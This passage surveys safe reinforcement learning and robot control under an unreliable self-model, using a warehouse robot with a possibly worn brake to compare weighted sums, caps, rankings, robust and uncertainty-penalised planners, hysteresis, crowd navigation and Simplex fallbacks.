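A strict ranking can also depend on a very small number. Suppose a parked robot blocks the aisle and has a 0.0001 chance of colliding with a forklift. Delivering slowly is now the safest action when $p$ is below 0.1, so the robot parks only above that point. With a weighted sum, the same change only moves the stopping point from 0.8 to 0.9.

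Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to rank objectives in order and compared them with agents that maximised reward under constraints. Their algorithms treat actions within a small tolerance of the best as equally good, which leaves some room to pursue the task. In one environment, the agent had to cross a grid with unsafe squares while random pushes moved it 10 per cent of the time. The safest agent used a ranking and earned no reward. Two other ranking agents were about as safe as two of the constrained agents and earned more reward than all the rest, so a ranking doesn't have to stop an agent from doing its task.

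In another environment, the agents drove a car through a busy junction. All of them had about the same collision cost as an agent acting at random, but they still learned to earn more reward. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully, because an agent that can't improve on its first objective still improves on its second. This may not be desirable when the first objective is safety. If a robot can't find a safer way to cross an aisle, its designers may want it to ask for help instead of crossing efficiently.

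### A cap, or slack around the safest action

Engineers usually write a cap as a *constrained Markov decision process*. A Markov decision process describes an agent that repeatedly chooses actions, each of which leads to a next state with some probability and brings a reward. The constrained version, which *CSPO* (2026) credits to Eitan Altman, adds a cost $c$ for harm. The agent looks for a policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing an action in each state, that solves

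$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d.$$

$J(\pi)$ is the expected total reward, $d$ is the cap, and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later steps count for less. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the cost can simply signal that the agent is in an unsafe state. If the cost is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and each delivery can have at most one collision, capping the expected cost of a delivery caps the chance of a collision.

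With a cap of 0.0005 per delivery, the robot slows above $p = 0.05$ and stops above $p = 0.5$. The designers don't have to say how many deliveries a collision is worth, and a more valuable parcel doesn't justify more risk. But the rule gives the robot no reason to reduce a risk that is already under the cap. At $p = 0.049$ it drives at full speed, for an expected loss of 4.9 units, when driving slowly would reduce that to 2.5. No single penalty per collision would give the same switching points, because the penalty would have to be about 4,400 units for the switch from fast to slow and 16,000 for the switch from slow to stopped.

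The standard cap, as defined in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), applies to an average, and an agent can exploit that. At $p = 0.1$, a full-speed delivery has a collision chance of 0.001, twice the cap, and a slow one has a chance of 0.0001. A robot that chose at random, driving at full speed 44 per cent of the time, would still meet the cap on average. Shakerinava and colleagues point out that the best policy under a cap may need to randomise in this way, while a strict ranking always has a best policy that doesn't. To rule this out, the designers can apply the cap to each delivery separately, as the switching points above assume. Small risks also add up across deliveries, so a fleet that made 1,000 deliveries right at the cap would average 0.5 collisions.

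A more serious problem is that sometimes no action meets the cap. Suppose the robot is already rolling towards a crossing, and its safest action has a 0.002 chance of a collision. A cap of 0.0005 rules out every action, so the robot has no way to choose between them. *LPPG-RL* (2025) makes the same criticism of methods that treat several constraints as equally important, because the agent can't tell which to break when they conflict.

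*Slack* solves this problem by measuring risk from the safest available action. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, rank the objectives and let the agent give up a little of a higher one to do better on the next. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the expected total for objective $i$ if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts as well as it can. From the actions $A_i(s)$ still allowed, the agent keeps

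$$A_{i+1}(s) = \Big\{a \in A_i(s) : \max_{a'} Q_i(s,a') - Q_i(s,a) \le \eta_i\Big\}, \qquad \eta_i = (1-\gamma)\,\delta_i,$$

and chooses among these by the next objective. Wray and colleagues prove that the total loss on objective $i$ is then at most $\delta_i$, even if the agent uses all its slack at every step. If the designers accept a total loss of 0.05 expected collisions and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the slack per decision is 0.0005.

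For a parked robot, this gives the same switching points as the cap, because its safest action carries no risk. For the rolling robot, the slack allows any action with a collision chance of up to 0.0025. Skalse and colleagues see it as a main advantage of rankings over constraints that designers don't need to know beforehand how much safety is attainable. The drawback is that the agent always finds some action acceptable, even when its safest one is very dangerous. A robot that uses slack therefore needs a separate signal to warn people when the lowest attainable risk is too high.

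Zoltán Gábor and colleagues had already studied rankings with thresholds for learning agents in 1998, according to *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026). Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein applied a ranking with slack to agents with incomplete models of the world. Their agents used feedback they received while acting to learn a penalty for harmful side effects, and the method reduced those side effects in three test domains. A penalty learned this way doesn't necessarily share every gap in the agent's own model.

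### Preparing for the worst self-model

An agent can avoid estimating $p$ by preparing for the worst self-model it considers possible. In a *robust Markov decision process*, which *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) traces to two papers of 2005, by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui, the agent has a set $\mathcal{P}$ of forward models instead of one. It solves

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; J_P(\pi),$$

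where $J_P(\pi)$ is the expected total reward if model $P$ is true.

If the robot's set contains a sound brake and a worn one, the worn brake is the worst case for both ways of driving. Full speed then costs 100, slow costs 12 and stopping costs 10, so the robot stops, even if only one brake in a million is worn. The robot is still comparing costs, although its choice looks like a strict ranking. If forfeiting the delivery cost 15 units, it would deliver slowly at any $p$. Designers can make the rule less extreme by adding the worn brake to the set only when $p$ passes a threshold such as 0.05. The robot would then drive at full speed below the threshold and stop above it, but would never drive slowly.

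Most methods for solving these problems assume that the set is *rectangular*, meaning that the worst case in one state does not restrict the worst case in another. *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that this assumption lets an agent find the best policy efficiently by working backwards from later states to earlier ones. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the subject, gives a quick check for rectangularity, which is to confirm that no unknown quantity affects what happens in two different states.

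A worn brake fails this check because it affects every stop. Suppose a route has one stop where overshooting hits a pallet and another where stopping short leaves the robot in a crossing. The same brake is unlikely to be too weak at the first stop and too strong at the second, but a rectangular set allows for both. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) warns that rectangular sets can be very conservative when errors have common causes, as they would after most self-model failures. Dropping the rectangularity assumption gives a more realistic worst case but usually makes the problem much harder to solve.

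### Penalising uncertainty

A planner can also subtract a penalty from its reward wherever its forward model is uncertain. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, developed this for agents that learn from recorded data and can't try anything out. The agent learns from the adjusted reward

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a),$$

where $u(s,a)$ estimates the forward model's error. If $u$ is never smaller than the true error and $\lambda$ is large enough, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

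$$J(\hat\pi) \ge \max_\pi \big\{ J(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\varepsilon_u(\pi) \big\},$$

where $\varepsilon_u(\pi)$ is the total uncertainty along the path that policy $\pi$ takes. In other words, the agent does nearly as well as the best policy that stays where its model is accurate.

In practice nobody can compute such a $u$. Yu and colleagues train several models and use the largest standard deviation any of them predicts. They say this estimate has no theoretical guarantee, and they set $\lambda$ by hand. On twelve sets of recordings from simulated walking robots, MOPO had the highest average score on six. When the agent had to use the recordings for a new task, such as jumping instead of running, MOPO outscored the best recorded attempt (4,017 against 1,809). But on one set that included expert behaviour, it scored 24 and simple imitation scored 112. *Reinforcement Learning based control of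 Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also reports that MOPO often can't match expert performance when the data contain it.

MOPO is also sensitive to $\lambda$. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) used a version of MOPO to train a legged robot. The policy's predicted and actual performance agreed well when $\lambda$ was 1.0, but when $\lambda$ was 0.5 or less, the policy did well in the model's predictions by exploiting their errors.

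A successor called MOBILE penalises uncertainty about how good the next state will be, rather than about which state it will be. The first kind of uncertainty is often more relevant. A robot that can't predict whether it will stop after 0.50 or 0.60 m is in little danger if the next five metres are clear. However, *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports that MOBILE estimates this uncertainty by random sampling, which makes the penalties noisy and causes problems in training.

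The same 2024 paper proposes replacing the sampling with a deterministic calculation. Neither version handles a worn brake, because models trained only on a sound one still make matching predictions about ordinary stops. Adding a model of the worn brake helps only partly. Suppose the robot measures its uncertainty by the spread between the two predictions, which is $0.10\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ metres. The spread peaks at 0.05 m when $p$ is 0.5 and falls to 0.01 m when $p$ is 0.99, so a robot that is nearly sure its brake is worn would receive almost no penalty. *Learning from World Feedback* points out that no general result guarantees that a model is uncertain where the risk is high, so designers have to check this for each model and environment.

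### Which inputs survive the failure

The table compares the rules whose switching points follow from the robot's figures.

| Rule | Slows above | Stops above | Designers set | Robot estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | $p = 0.022$ | $p = 0.8$ | Price of a collision, cost of delay | $p$, chance of collision for each action |
| Weighted sum, price rising with $p$ | $p = 0.019$ | $p = 0.24$ | The same, and how fast the price rises | The same |
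| Strict ranking | Never slows | $p = 0$ | Cost of delay, for ties | Which action is safest |
| Cap of 0.0005, or equal slack | $p = 0.05$ | $p = 0.5$ | Cap or slack, cost of delay | $p$, chance of collision for each action |
| Worst case over both brakes | Never slows | Always stopped | Set of self-models, price of a collision, cost of delay | Chance of collision under each self-model |

The rules differ in the information they use. A weighted sum uses both the size of the harm and its probability $p$. A cap doesn't use the size, a worst-case rule doesn't use $p$, and a strict ranking uses only the order of the risks. A rule that uses more information makes better choices when that information is right, but has more ways to go wrong when it isn't.

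A self-model failure makes an agent's probabilities less reliable but doesn't change the value of a collision or a delivery. Suppose the robot has reached $p = 0.355$ and believes that a slow delivery with a worn brake has a 0.001 chance of a collision, but the true chance is 0.005. By the robot's figures, delivering slowly has an expected loss of 5.55 units, so a weighted sum favors going ahead. The true expected loss is 19.75, nearly twice that of stopping. A cap also permits the delivery, and the robot unknowingly exceeds it by a factor of about 3.5. A strict ranking still selects the right action, parking, because it is the safest with either figure.

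An unfamiliar fault is worse, because neither of the possibilities that $p$ weighs is then true. Suppose the robot takes 1.20 m to stop. That distance is twelve standard deviations beyond what the worn-brake model predicts, and the sound-brake model fits even less well, so neither is right. Bayes' rule would still make a worn brake almost certain, because it compares only those two models. If forfeiting the delivery meant a loss of 15 units, a weighted sum and a worst-case rule over the two known brake conditions would both have the robot deliver slowly, because the loss calculated from those models would be only 12. The robot therefore has to check how well its best explanation fits, as well as which explanation is most probable.

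### Always first, or only beyond a switching point

Safety can rank first however good the self-model is (*permanent precedence*), or only once doubt about the self-model passes a switching point (*conditional precedence*). The two can produce similar behaviour. A robot with a permanent cap drives at full speed while $p$ is low and parks when $p$ is high, so its behaviour has switching points even though its ranking never changes.

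Wray and colleagues built a planner with conditional precedence, meaning that the order of its goals depends on the situation. It chooses routes for a car that can drive itself on main roads and whose driver may become tired along the way. While the driver is alert, the planner minimises travel time, but it can accept up to 10 seconds of delay to use roads where the car can drive itself. When the driver is tired, it puts sparing the driver first. On a map of Boston, it chose direct routes for an alert driver and longer ones with more self-driving for a tired one. A robot could similarly reorder its goals when it doubts its self-model, but it would have to infer whether the self-model had failed, whereas the planner was given the driver's true state.

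Wray and colleagues also prove that no fixed set of weights can reproduce some of these conditional rankings. In their example, one state requires a weight above a certain value and another requires a weight below it. They chose conditional rankings with slack because a strict order rules out accepting a minimal risk for a large saving. Most of the reasons for putting safety first also apply only when predictions are poor. While its self-model is accurate, the robot can knowingly accept a minimal risk for a large saving.

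The main argument for permanent precedence is that it doesn't depend on the agent noticing a failure. If a robot overlooks its worn brake, a conditional ranking never takes effect. The same mistake affects a permanent cap to the extent that the cap relies on $p$, but it doesn't affect a permanent speed limit near people. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* describes filters that remove or replace unsafe actions before the agent carries them out, so that safety has priority while the agent is still learning. Some of these filters check safety with a learned model, which would make them vulnerable to unnoticed failures again.

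Permanent precedence is also simpler to analyse. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption about discounting, a single strict ranking has a policy that is best wherever the agent starts. Wray and colleagues' planner uses several rankings, and their proof that it converges assumes that the group of states with the largest errors settles first and then stays fixed.

Designers who use a conditional ranking still have to trade off safety against the task when they choose the switching point. *SAFE-CHEM* (2026), a method for laboratory robots, hands control to a backup controller when candidate actions disagree more than they did in successful runs and the disagreement persists. The designers tune how long it must persist to balance safety against finishing the task. False alarms are a problem even for a sound policy. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) notes that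 an agent may fall back unnecessarily, treating a safe action as unsafe only because it hasn't learned enough yet.

The warehouse robot's switching point depends on how wrong its collision estimates might be. If the true chance of a collision is $k$ times the robot's estimate $p$, a slow delivery has an expected loss of $2 + 10kp$, and the robot should stop when $p$ is above $0.8/k$. Designers who suspect the estimates are too low by up to a factor of eight would make it stop above 0.1. If they have no idea how large $k$ might be, as after an unfamiliar fault, no value of $p$ is a sound switching point.

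The robot could use both kinds of precedence. It could keep its cap at all times, and restrict itself to actions that are safe without the brake once its errors no longer fit any of its models. The cap would still allow ordinary deliveries, and the restriction would not depend on the collision figures, which would be unreliable by then.

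## What caution costs

A robot that slows down whenever it doubts its brake will often do so when the brake is sound. Designers can judge whether this caution is worthwhile by comparing the time lost with the collisions avoided over many deliveries. Suppose the warehouse robot makes 1,000 deliveries, tests its brake once before each, and interprets each result afresh, starting from the 1 per cent prior chance of wear. On average, the brake will be sound for 990 deliveries and worn for 10.

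At 10,000 units per collision, the robot should slow down when the probability of wear passes 0.022. A single stop longer than about 0.570 m raises the probability past that threshold. A sound brake produces a stop that long 8.0 per cent of the time, so the robot makes about 79 deliveries slowly for no benefit. A worn brake stops the robot in a shorter distance than that 27.6 per cent of the time, so the robot makes about three of its ten dangerous deliveries at full speed. The table compares this threshold with others and leaves out parking, which would change the total by less than one unit.

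| Slows after a stop longer than | Sound brakes slowed | Worn brakes missed | Cost to the task (units) | Expected collisions | Total expected cost (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never slows | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0.100 | 1,000 |
| 0.65 m | 0.1% | 84.1% | 6 | 0.086 | 863 |
| 0.60 m | 2.3% | 50.0% | 55 | 0.055 | 605 |
| 0.570 m | 8.0% | 27.6% | 173 | 0.035 | 521 |
| 0.55 m | 15.9% | 15.9% | 331 | 0.024 | 574 |
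| 0.50 m | 50.0% | 2.3% | 1,010 | 0.012 | 1,130 |
| Always slows | 100% | 0% | 2,000 | 0.010 | 2,100 |

Each step down the table improves safety but sacrifices more task performance per avoided collision. Lowering the threshold from 0.60 to 0.570 m reduces task performance by about 118 units and avoids 0.020 collisions, a loss of roughly 5,800 units per avoided collision. That is worthwhile when the penalty for a collision is 10,000 units. The loss rises to about 15,000 units per avoided collision between 0.570 and 0.55 m, and to about 480,000 between 0.50 m and constant caution. Designers who would rather not assign a penalty to collisions can limit how often they occur instead. If they accept 0.05 collisions per 1,000 deliveries, the threshold should be about 0.593 m.

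Progress is much easier to measure than safety. With the best threshold, the robot has a collision about once in 29,000 deliveries, compared with once in 10,000 if it never slows. A trial of 1,000 deliveries would probably end without a collision either way. Designers therefore have to calculate the collision rate from estimates of how often the robot misses a worn brake and how dangerous a miss is, and an error in either estimate carries into the result.

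### When constant caution pays

If the brake test is free and the designers know the right figures, a robot that uses the test can't do worse on average than one that always drives slowly, because it could ignore the result and drive slowly too. But designers may set a threshold and not update it when the figures change. The next table shows the total expected cost in two such cases, again with only two speeds.

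| | Never slows | Always slows | Keeps the 0.570 m threshold | Resets the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 1,000 | 2,100 | 521 | 521 |
| A collision costs 100,000 units | 10,000 | 3,000 | 3,658 | 2,174 |
| 10% of brakes are worn | 10,000 | 3,000 | 3,773 | 2,274 |

The old threshold is worse than constant caution if the loss from a collision exceeds about 73,500 units or if more than about 7 per cent of brakes are worn. In both cases shown, the designers should lower the threshold to about 0.51 m.

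Constant caution can also be the better policy because testing takes time. With the original figures, testing saves 479 units per 1,000 deliveries compared with never slowing, so each test is worth at most about 0.48 units. If half the brakes were worn, testing would save only about 100 units compared with always driving slowly. If each test then used more than 0.1 units, the robot should skip it and drive slowly. An agent with an unfamiliar fault is in a similar position, because it doesn't yet know how to read the results of its tests.

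### Switching back and forth

Judging every stop afresh would also make a robot with a worn brake change speed about 400 times in 1,000 deliveries, because more than a quarter of its stops look normal. The crashes of Kahl and colleagues' spaceship agent showed that changing more often doesn't necessarily make an agent safer.

The usual remedy is *hysteresis*, which means using different thresholds for entering and leaving the cautious mode. Suppose the robot slows down after a stop longer than 0.570 m but speeds up again only after one shorter than 0.50 m. If the brake's condition doesn't change, a robot with a worn brake changes speed about 44 times instead of 400, and drives slowly 97 per cent of the time instead of 72. A robot with a sound brake also drives slowly more often, 14 per cent of the time instead of 8. The total expected loss still falls, from 521 to about 420 units, because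 a bad stop can keep the robot slow even after a somewhat better one. Carrying the probability of wear over from one stop to the next would have a similar benefit.

Control engineers often pair a fast controller with a safer one, an arrangement known as the Simplex architecture. In *Barrier Pairs for Safety Control of Uncertain Output Feedback Systems* (2022), the safety controller takes over when an estimate of danger reaches an upper threshold and returns control only when the estimate falls below a lower one. According to *SOTER* (2018), which presents a framework for programming robots, a wider gap may reduce switching but keeps the conservative controller in charge for longer.

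Designers can also delay the system's return to its normal controller. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the system to spend a minimum time under the safer controller, because switching too quickly between controllers can make a system unstable even if each controller is stable on its own. *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023) lets the system return to the normal controller only after the risk has been acceptable for a set number of seconds.

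Economists reached the same rule by studying firms. *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) models a firm that can open or close as the price of its product drifts at random. Suppose the firm makes one unit a year at a running cost of 10, opening costs 20, closing costs 10, and interest is 5 per cent. It should open only at some price above 11 and close only at some price below 9.5. Between those two prices it should stay as it is, since the price may soon move back. Dixit found that the gap between them is significant even when the costs of opening and closing are small.

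The robot's two mistakes differ more in severity than the firm's do. Slowing down too late risks a collision, whereas speeding up too late loses 2 units per delivery. That is a reason to widen the gap by making the cautious mode harder to leave but no harder to enter.

### Drivers who look away from the road

People also become less efficient when they switch their attention between tasks. In *Multitasking in Driving as Optimal Adaptation Under Uncertainty*, Jokinen, Kujala and Oulasvirta (2020) put 12 experienced drivers in a simulator. The drivers had to keep to the centre lane at a fixed 60 or 120 km/h while checking whether a small display of six or nine three-letter codes included a particular one. They couldn't watch the road while they searched. Each driver did 24 searches in each of the four combinations of speed and number of codes.

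A driver who looks away from the road has to steer by prediction, and she becomes less certain of her position in the lane until she looks back. Jokinen and colleagues found no significant effect of speed on the number or length of drivers' glances at a display, even though a car at 120 km/h covers 33 m during a one-second glance, twice as far as at 60 km/h. The car did wander more at the higher speed, which added 0.06 m to the standard deviation of its position in the lane, from a baseline of 0.08 m. Three more items on the display added 0.5 glances per search, 0.2 seconds per glance and 0.03 m to that standard deviation. The drivers thus adapted their glances more clearly to the number of items than to speed, although a study of 12 people could easily miss a small effect of speed.

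The researchers compared the drivers with a computer model that uses its own forward model to steer whenever its attention is on the display. A supervisor inside the model compares the expected gain from each task, and it loses time whenever it switches. Although the model was penalised in training for leaving the lane, the car wandered more at the higher speed or with more items to search. Jokinen and colleagues conclude that some unsafe driving is rational for an agent with limited attention. However, their model is weakest on the measure closest to safety, which is how often the car left its lane. That measure accounted for five of the eight differences between conditions, out of 60, for which the model predicted the wrong direction.

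The simulator fixed the drivers' speed, so the study can't show whether they would have chosen to slow down, as the warehouse robot does.

### The freezing robot problem

Too much caution can stop a robot altogether. In 2010 Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the *freezing robot problem*, in which a robot in a dense crowd decides that every way forward is unsafe and stops or makes needless detours, even though a usable path typically exists. The obvious explanation is growing uncertainty. If the robot merely extrapolates each person's movement, the area where that person might be grows as the robot predicts further ahead, until these areas cover the whole floor.

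Doubt about the robot's own actions would have a similar effect. Suppose a robot allows for a stopping distance three standard deviations longer than average. With a reliable brake it needs 0.65 m of clear floor, but with an erratic one, whose stopping distance has a standard deviation of 0.20 m, it needs 1.10 m. In a crowd that leaves gaps of 1 m, the robot can move if its brake is reliable but freezes if it is erratic.

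Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that better prediction alone won't ensure that a robot can find a good path through a dense crowd. Even if the robot knew exactly where everyone would walk, each extra person would leave less free floor, until no good path remained. For example, people walking towards it shoulder to shoulder leave no gap, but they might well part to let it through. On this view, the main mistake is to assume that people's paths don't depend on what the robot does.

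His remedy is to predict the robot's path and the people's paths together. The planner starts with a separate prediction for each. It then multiplies the probability of any set of paths by

$$1 - \alpha\, e^{-d/(2h^2)}$$

for every pair of agents at every future moment. Here $d$ is the distance between the two, $h$ sets the safety margin, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the margin counts. Sets of paths in which two agents nearly collide become improbable, and the robot takes the first step of the most probable set. If someone doesn't make way, new observations outweigh the expectation that she will, and the robot goes around her.

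Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested this remedy over 488 runs in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. The robot had to cross 6 m of floor. If it came within 1 m of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision, an operator stopped it and the run counted as unsafe. A planner that ignored cooperation was unsafe in 63 per cent of 126 runs, compared with 19 per cent of 108 runs for one that expected people to cooperate. The operator stayed within a few metres of the robot, which probably influenced the crowd.

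Many of the first planner's failures came from excessive caution. It moved the robot slowly along the walls to keep away from people, but the robot couldn't control its movements precisely enough to do that without risking a collision. Another planner drove the robot straight ahead at whatever speed it estimated to be safe. It had no unsafe runs, but it stopped making progress when the crowd was denser than 0.55 people per square metre.

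Later tests suggest that robots can't always count on cooperation. In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) had 80 people work in pairs to build towers of blocks in a 3.5 m square while a robot moved among them. People did less than the robot to avoid collisions, and at one of the two sites their movements on average made a collision slightly more likely. Pairs were less productive when the robot used either of the two planners that modelled cooperation than when it ignored people completely. Better predictions went with lower productivity. But the robot never exceeded 0.3 m/s, and the study measured productivity and comfort, so it doesn't overturn the safety findings from the cafeteria.

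In *Deploying SICNav in the Field*, Samavi, Bhutani and colleagues (2025) drove a robot 6.73 km around a Munich campus with a planner that takes people's reactions into account. An operator had to take over 49 times, or about once every 2.3 minutes. More than half of these takeovers were on pavements and nearby areas, probably because the robot couldn't detect downward steps. The field test didn't compare the planner with any other. In a simulated corridor, the advantages of different planners shrank once the noise in their position and speed estimates passed a certain level. Planning around people's reactions may therefore help least when an agent's estimates are already poor.

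*Frozone* (2020) steers the robot away from places where pedestrians are likely to trap it. It aims only to make freezing rarer in moderately dense crowds, since freezing is hard to avoid completely in denser ones unless people cooperate.

### Warnings that people stop heeding

The warehouse robot makes 86 of every 1,000 deliveries slowly, and in 79 of those its brake is sound. So even at the threshold with the lowest expected cost, 92 per cent of its warnings are false. If the robot asked a worker to check the brake each time, the worker might soon stop checking.

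Other alarm systems have the same problem. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers set alarm thresholds very low to avoid missing a critical event. The resulting false alarms can make people trust the system less, respond more slowly and ignore more warnings. Studies cited in *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* found that 80 to 99 per cent of hospital alarms are false or clinically unimportant. Hospital staff sometimes silence, ignore or disable alarms. *A systematic review of tagging as a method to reduce theft* cites a study of 4,000 shop alarms in which staff responded to only 18 per cent.

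Reducing the number of alarms can help people respond to them. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* compared 15 people using default hospital alarm settings with 15 whose settings suited the patient's condition. The second group had fewer alarms and a higher response rate. Response rates also fell as perceived workload rose (a correlation of −0.54), but the settings probably affected both, so this doesn't show that workload was the cause. *Automated surveillance of 911 call data for detection of possible water contamination* describes a system that raised 85 alarms, about five a month, all false. Health officials found the alarms too frequent, and the operators added a stricter rule.

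The evidence on drivers is mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* found that people ignored warnings whether or not they were fairly reliable. Some earlier simulator studies found that people complied with warnings about equally often at different false-alarm rates. One found that false alarms had an advantage, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

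None of these studies involved a robot that slows itself down, but the warehouse figures show how much people's reactions could matter. If workers cancelled half of the slow deliveries at random, the expected cost would rise from 521 to about 761 units. A threshold of 0.60 m leads to only about 28 slow deliveries and has an expected cost of 605 units if nobody cancels any. It would be the better choice if workers would otherwise cancel more than about 18 per cent of slow deliveries and the higher threshold stopped them from cancelling. The threshold with the lowest expected cost when nobody cancels may therefore be too low in practice.

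### When the delay does the harm

In these calculations, a slow delivery wastes time but hurts nobody. Suppose a hospital uses the same robot to carry blood to operating theatres. By slowing 86 deliveries in 1,000, the robot prevents about 0.065 collisions. If each slow delivery had more than a 0.075 per cent chance of causing harm as serious as a collision, the robot's caution would do more harm than it prevented.

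Designers can allow for this by adding the expected harm from delay to the penalty for driving slowly. A 0.1 per cent chance of harm from delay adds 10 units, so the robot should slow down only when the probability of wear is above 0.133, or after a single stop longer than about 0.618 m. If the chance of harm from delay is above 0.88 per cent, driving slowly is worse than driving at full speed even when the brake is certainly worn, because slowing down lowers the chance of a collision by only 0.9 percentage points and also loses 2 units on the task.

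This calculation treats harm to a waiting patient and harm to a person the robot hits as interchangeable, which the hospital may not accept. The robot also has to know what it is carrying, because a threshold suited to routine supplies would slow it too readily in an emergency, while one suited to emergencies would let it take needless risks when delivering clean laundry.

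## Choosing what to do when actions cannot be predicted

When the robot doubts its brake enough to give up normal deliveries, it still has to choose another action. The first requirement for this fallback is that it must not depend on the part of the self-model that has failed. For example, a robot with a worn brake can't fall back on braking, but it may be able to cut the motors and let friction stop the wheels if the floor is level and there is enough room to roll to a stop.

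Designers can check this in advance by listing every part and prediction that a fallback uses, then crossing out whatever the fault would take away. A fallback often depends on more than it first appears to. A robot that drives back to its charging dock needs its motors, steering, brake, map and distance sensor, whereas a parked robot only has to stay where it is.

### What each fallback needs

| Fallback | What must still hold | When it goes wrong |
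|---|---|---|
| Do nothing new | The current command is harmless if it continues | The agent is moving, or is holding something up |
| Slow down | The agent can lose speed without the failed part | Speed is what keeps it safe |
| Use only well-predicted actions | The agent knows which part failed | The diagnosis is wrong |
| Stop | The agent has a working way to stop and a harmless place to do it | Somebody needs it to move |
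| Retreat to a known state | A whole series of actions works as predicted | The way back is long or passes people |
| Switch to a simpler controller | The simpler controller is right about the body | The fault is in the body |
| Hand over to a person | The agent can call for help and wait safely | The person arrives too late or has only the faulty controls |

Doing nothing is the same as stopping only if the agent is already at rest. A rolling robot that gets no new command may keep rolling, and a robot arm that loses power may drop what it is holding. Designers therefore have to decide what each motor should do when commands stop.

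Slowing down can help even when nobody has identified the fault. Suppose such a fault lengthens the warehouse robot's stopping distance to 1.20 m. If stopping distance still grows with the square of speed, the robot will stop in about 0.30 m at half speed, whatever the cause. It will also have twice as long to notice a problem before it reaches an obstacle.

An agent can keep doing something useful by taking only actions it predicts well, but only if it has correctly diagnosed why its other predictions fail. In the earlier example, a worn brake and a wet floor were equally probable after three long stops. If the robot assumed the brake was worn, it might turn on the spot, since that doesn't involve braking, and its wheels might slip if the floor was actually wet. Until it can tell the two causes apart, it should use only actions it can predict under both, such as staying still and sounding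 its horn.

Retreating can demand more of an agent than the task did, even though it sounds cautious. If a robot needs 20 manoeuvres to return to its dock and each has a 99 per cent chance of going as predicted, it has only an 82 per cent chance of getting there without a surprise. A program that has lost track of its edits may be able to restore a saved copy of its files in one step. But restoring files means writing to the disk, so an agent whose writes have been failing silently can't rely on that either. A separate system should restore the files, and something other than the agent's own success message should confirm that it worked.

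### A simple controller in reserve

In the Simplex architecture, engineers build a fallback before the system starts work. *SOTER*, which credits the idea to a 2001 article by Lui Sha, describes three parts. An advanced controller does the task well, but nobody has proved it safe. A safe controller, which performs worse, is one that its designers have shown keeps the system out of danger. A decision module monitors the system and chooses which controller is in charge. In *SOTER on ROS* (2020), a version for widely used robot software, the advanced controller may contain learned components that engineers find hard to verify, while the monitor is certified.

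The decision module must switch while the safe controller can still recover. Suppose it checks the system at intervals of $\Delta$ seconds. At each check, it works out every state $s'$ that the system could reach from its current state $s$ in the next $2\Delta$ seconds, whatever commands the advanced controller gives. It switches to the safe controller if

$$\text{Reach}(s, 2\Delta) \not\subseteq S_{\text{safe}},$$

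meaning that at least one of those states lies outside the safe set. Looking ahead by two intervals leaves time to act. If the check finds no danger, the system will be safe until the next check and for at least one more interval after that. If the next check does find danger, the safe controller can take over within the remaining interval. Once it has brought the system well inside the safe set, the decision module hands control back.

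The warehouse robot's safe controller could just brake. Suppose the robot drives at up to 1 m/s and the decision module checks ten times a second. With sound brakes, the robot needs 0.65 m to stop, including a margin of three standard deviations, so a state is safe if the nearest obstacle is at least that far ahead. The robot can cover 0.20 m in two intervals, so the decision module switches to the safe controller when an obstacle is closer than 0.85 m. If the obstacle is just beyond 0.85 m at one check, it will be about 0.75 m away at the next, and the robot will begin to brake before the gap shrinks to 0.65 m.

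*SOTER* proves that a system built this way never leaves the safe set if certain conditions hold. The designers must show that the safe controller can keep the system safe indefinitely from any safe state, and they need accurate estimates of the current state. The only thing they have to prove about the advanced controller is which commands it can give. In the main case study, a surveillance drone, they also assume that there is no wind and that every obstacle is fixed and known.

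Simplex protects a system from a bad controller, but its safe controller, like the backup manoeuvres described earlier, may fail once the body has changed. If the robot's brake wears out and the designers haven't updated their figures, about 16 per cent of stops that begin 0.65 m from an obstacle will end in a collision. The designers could plan for a worn brake by increasing the switching distance to 0.95 m, which would cause more interruptions, but a stop that took 1.20 m would still end in a collision.

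The drone experiments show how much the arrangement slows flight when the model is good. With the advanced controller alone, the drone took an average of 10 seconds to fly from the first of four points to the last, but it could collide with obstacles. It took 14 seconds with Simplex and 24 with the safe controller alone. In 104 hours of simulated flight, covering about 1,505 km, the advanced controller flew the drone more than 96 per cent of the time. *SOTER* reports that a safe controller took over 109 times, avoiding a possible failure each time.

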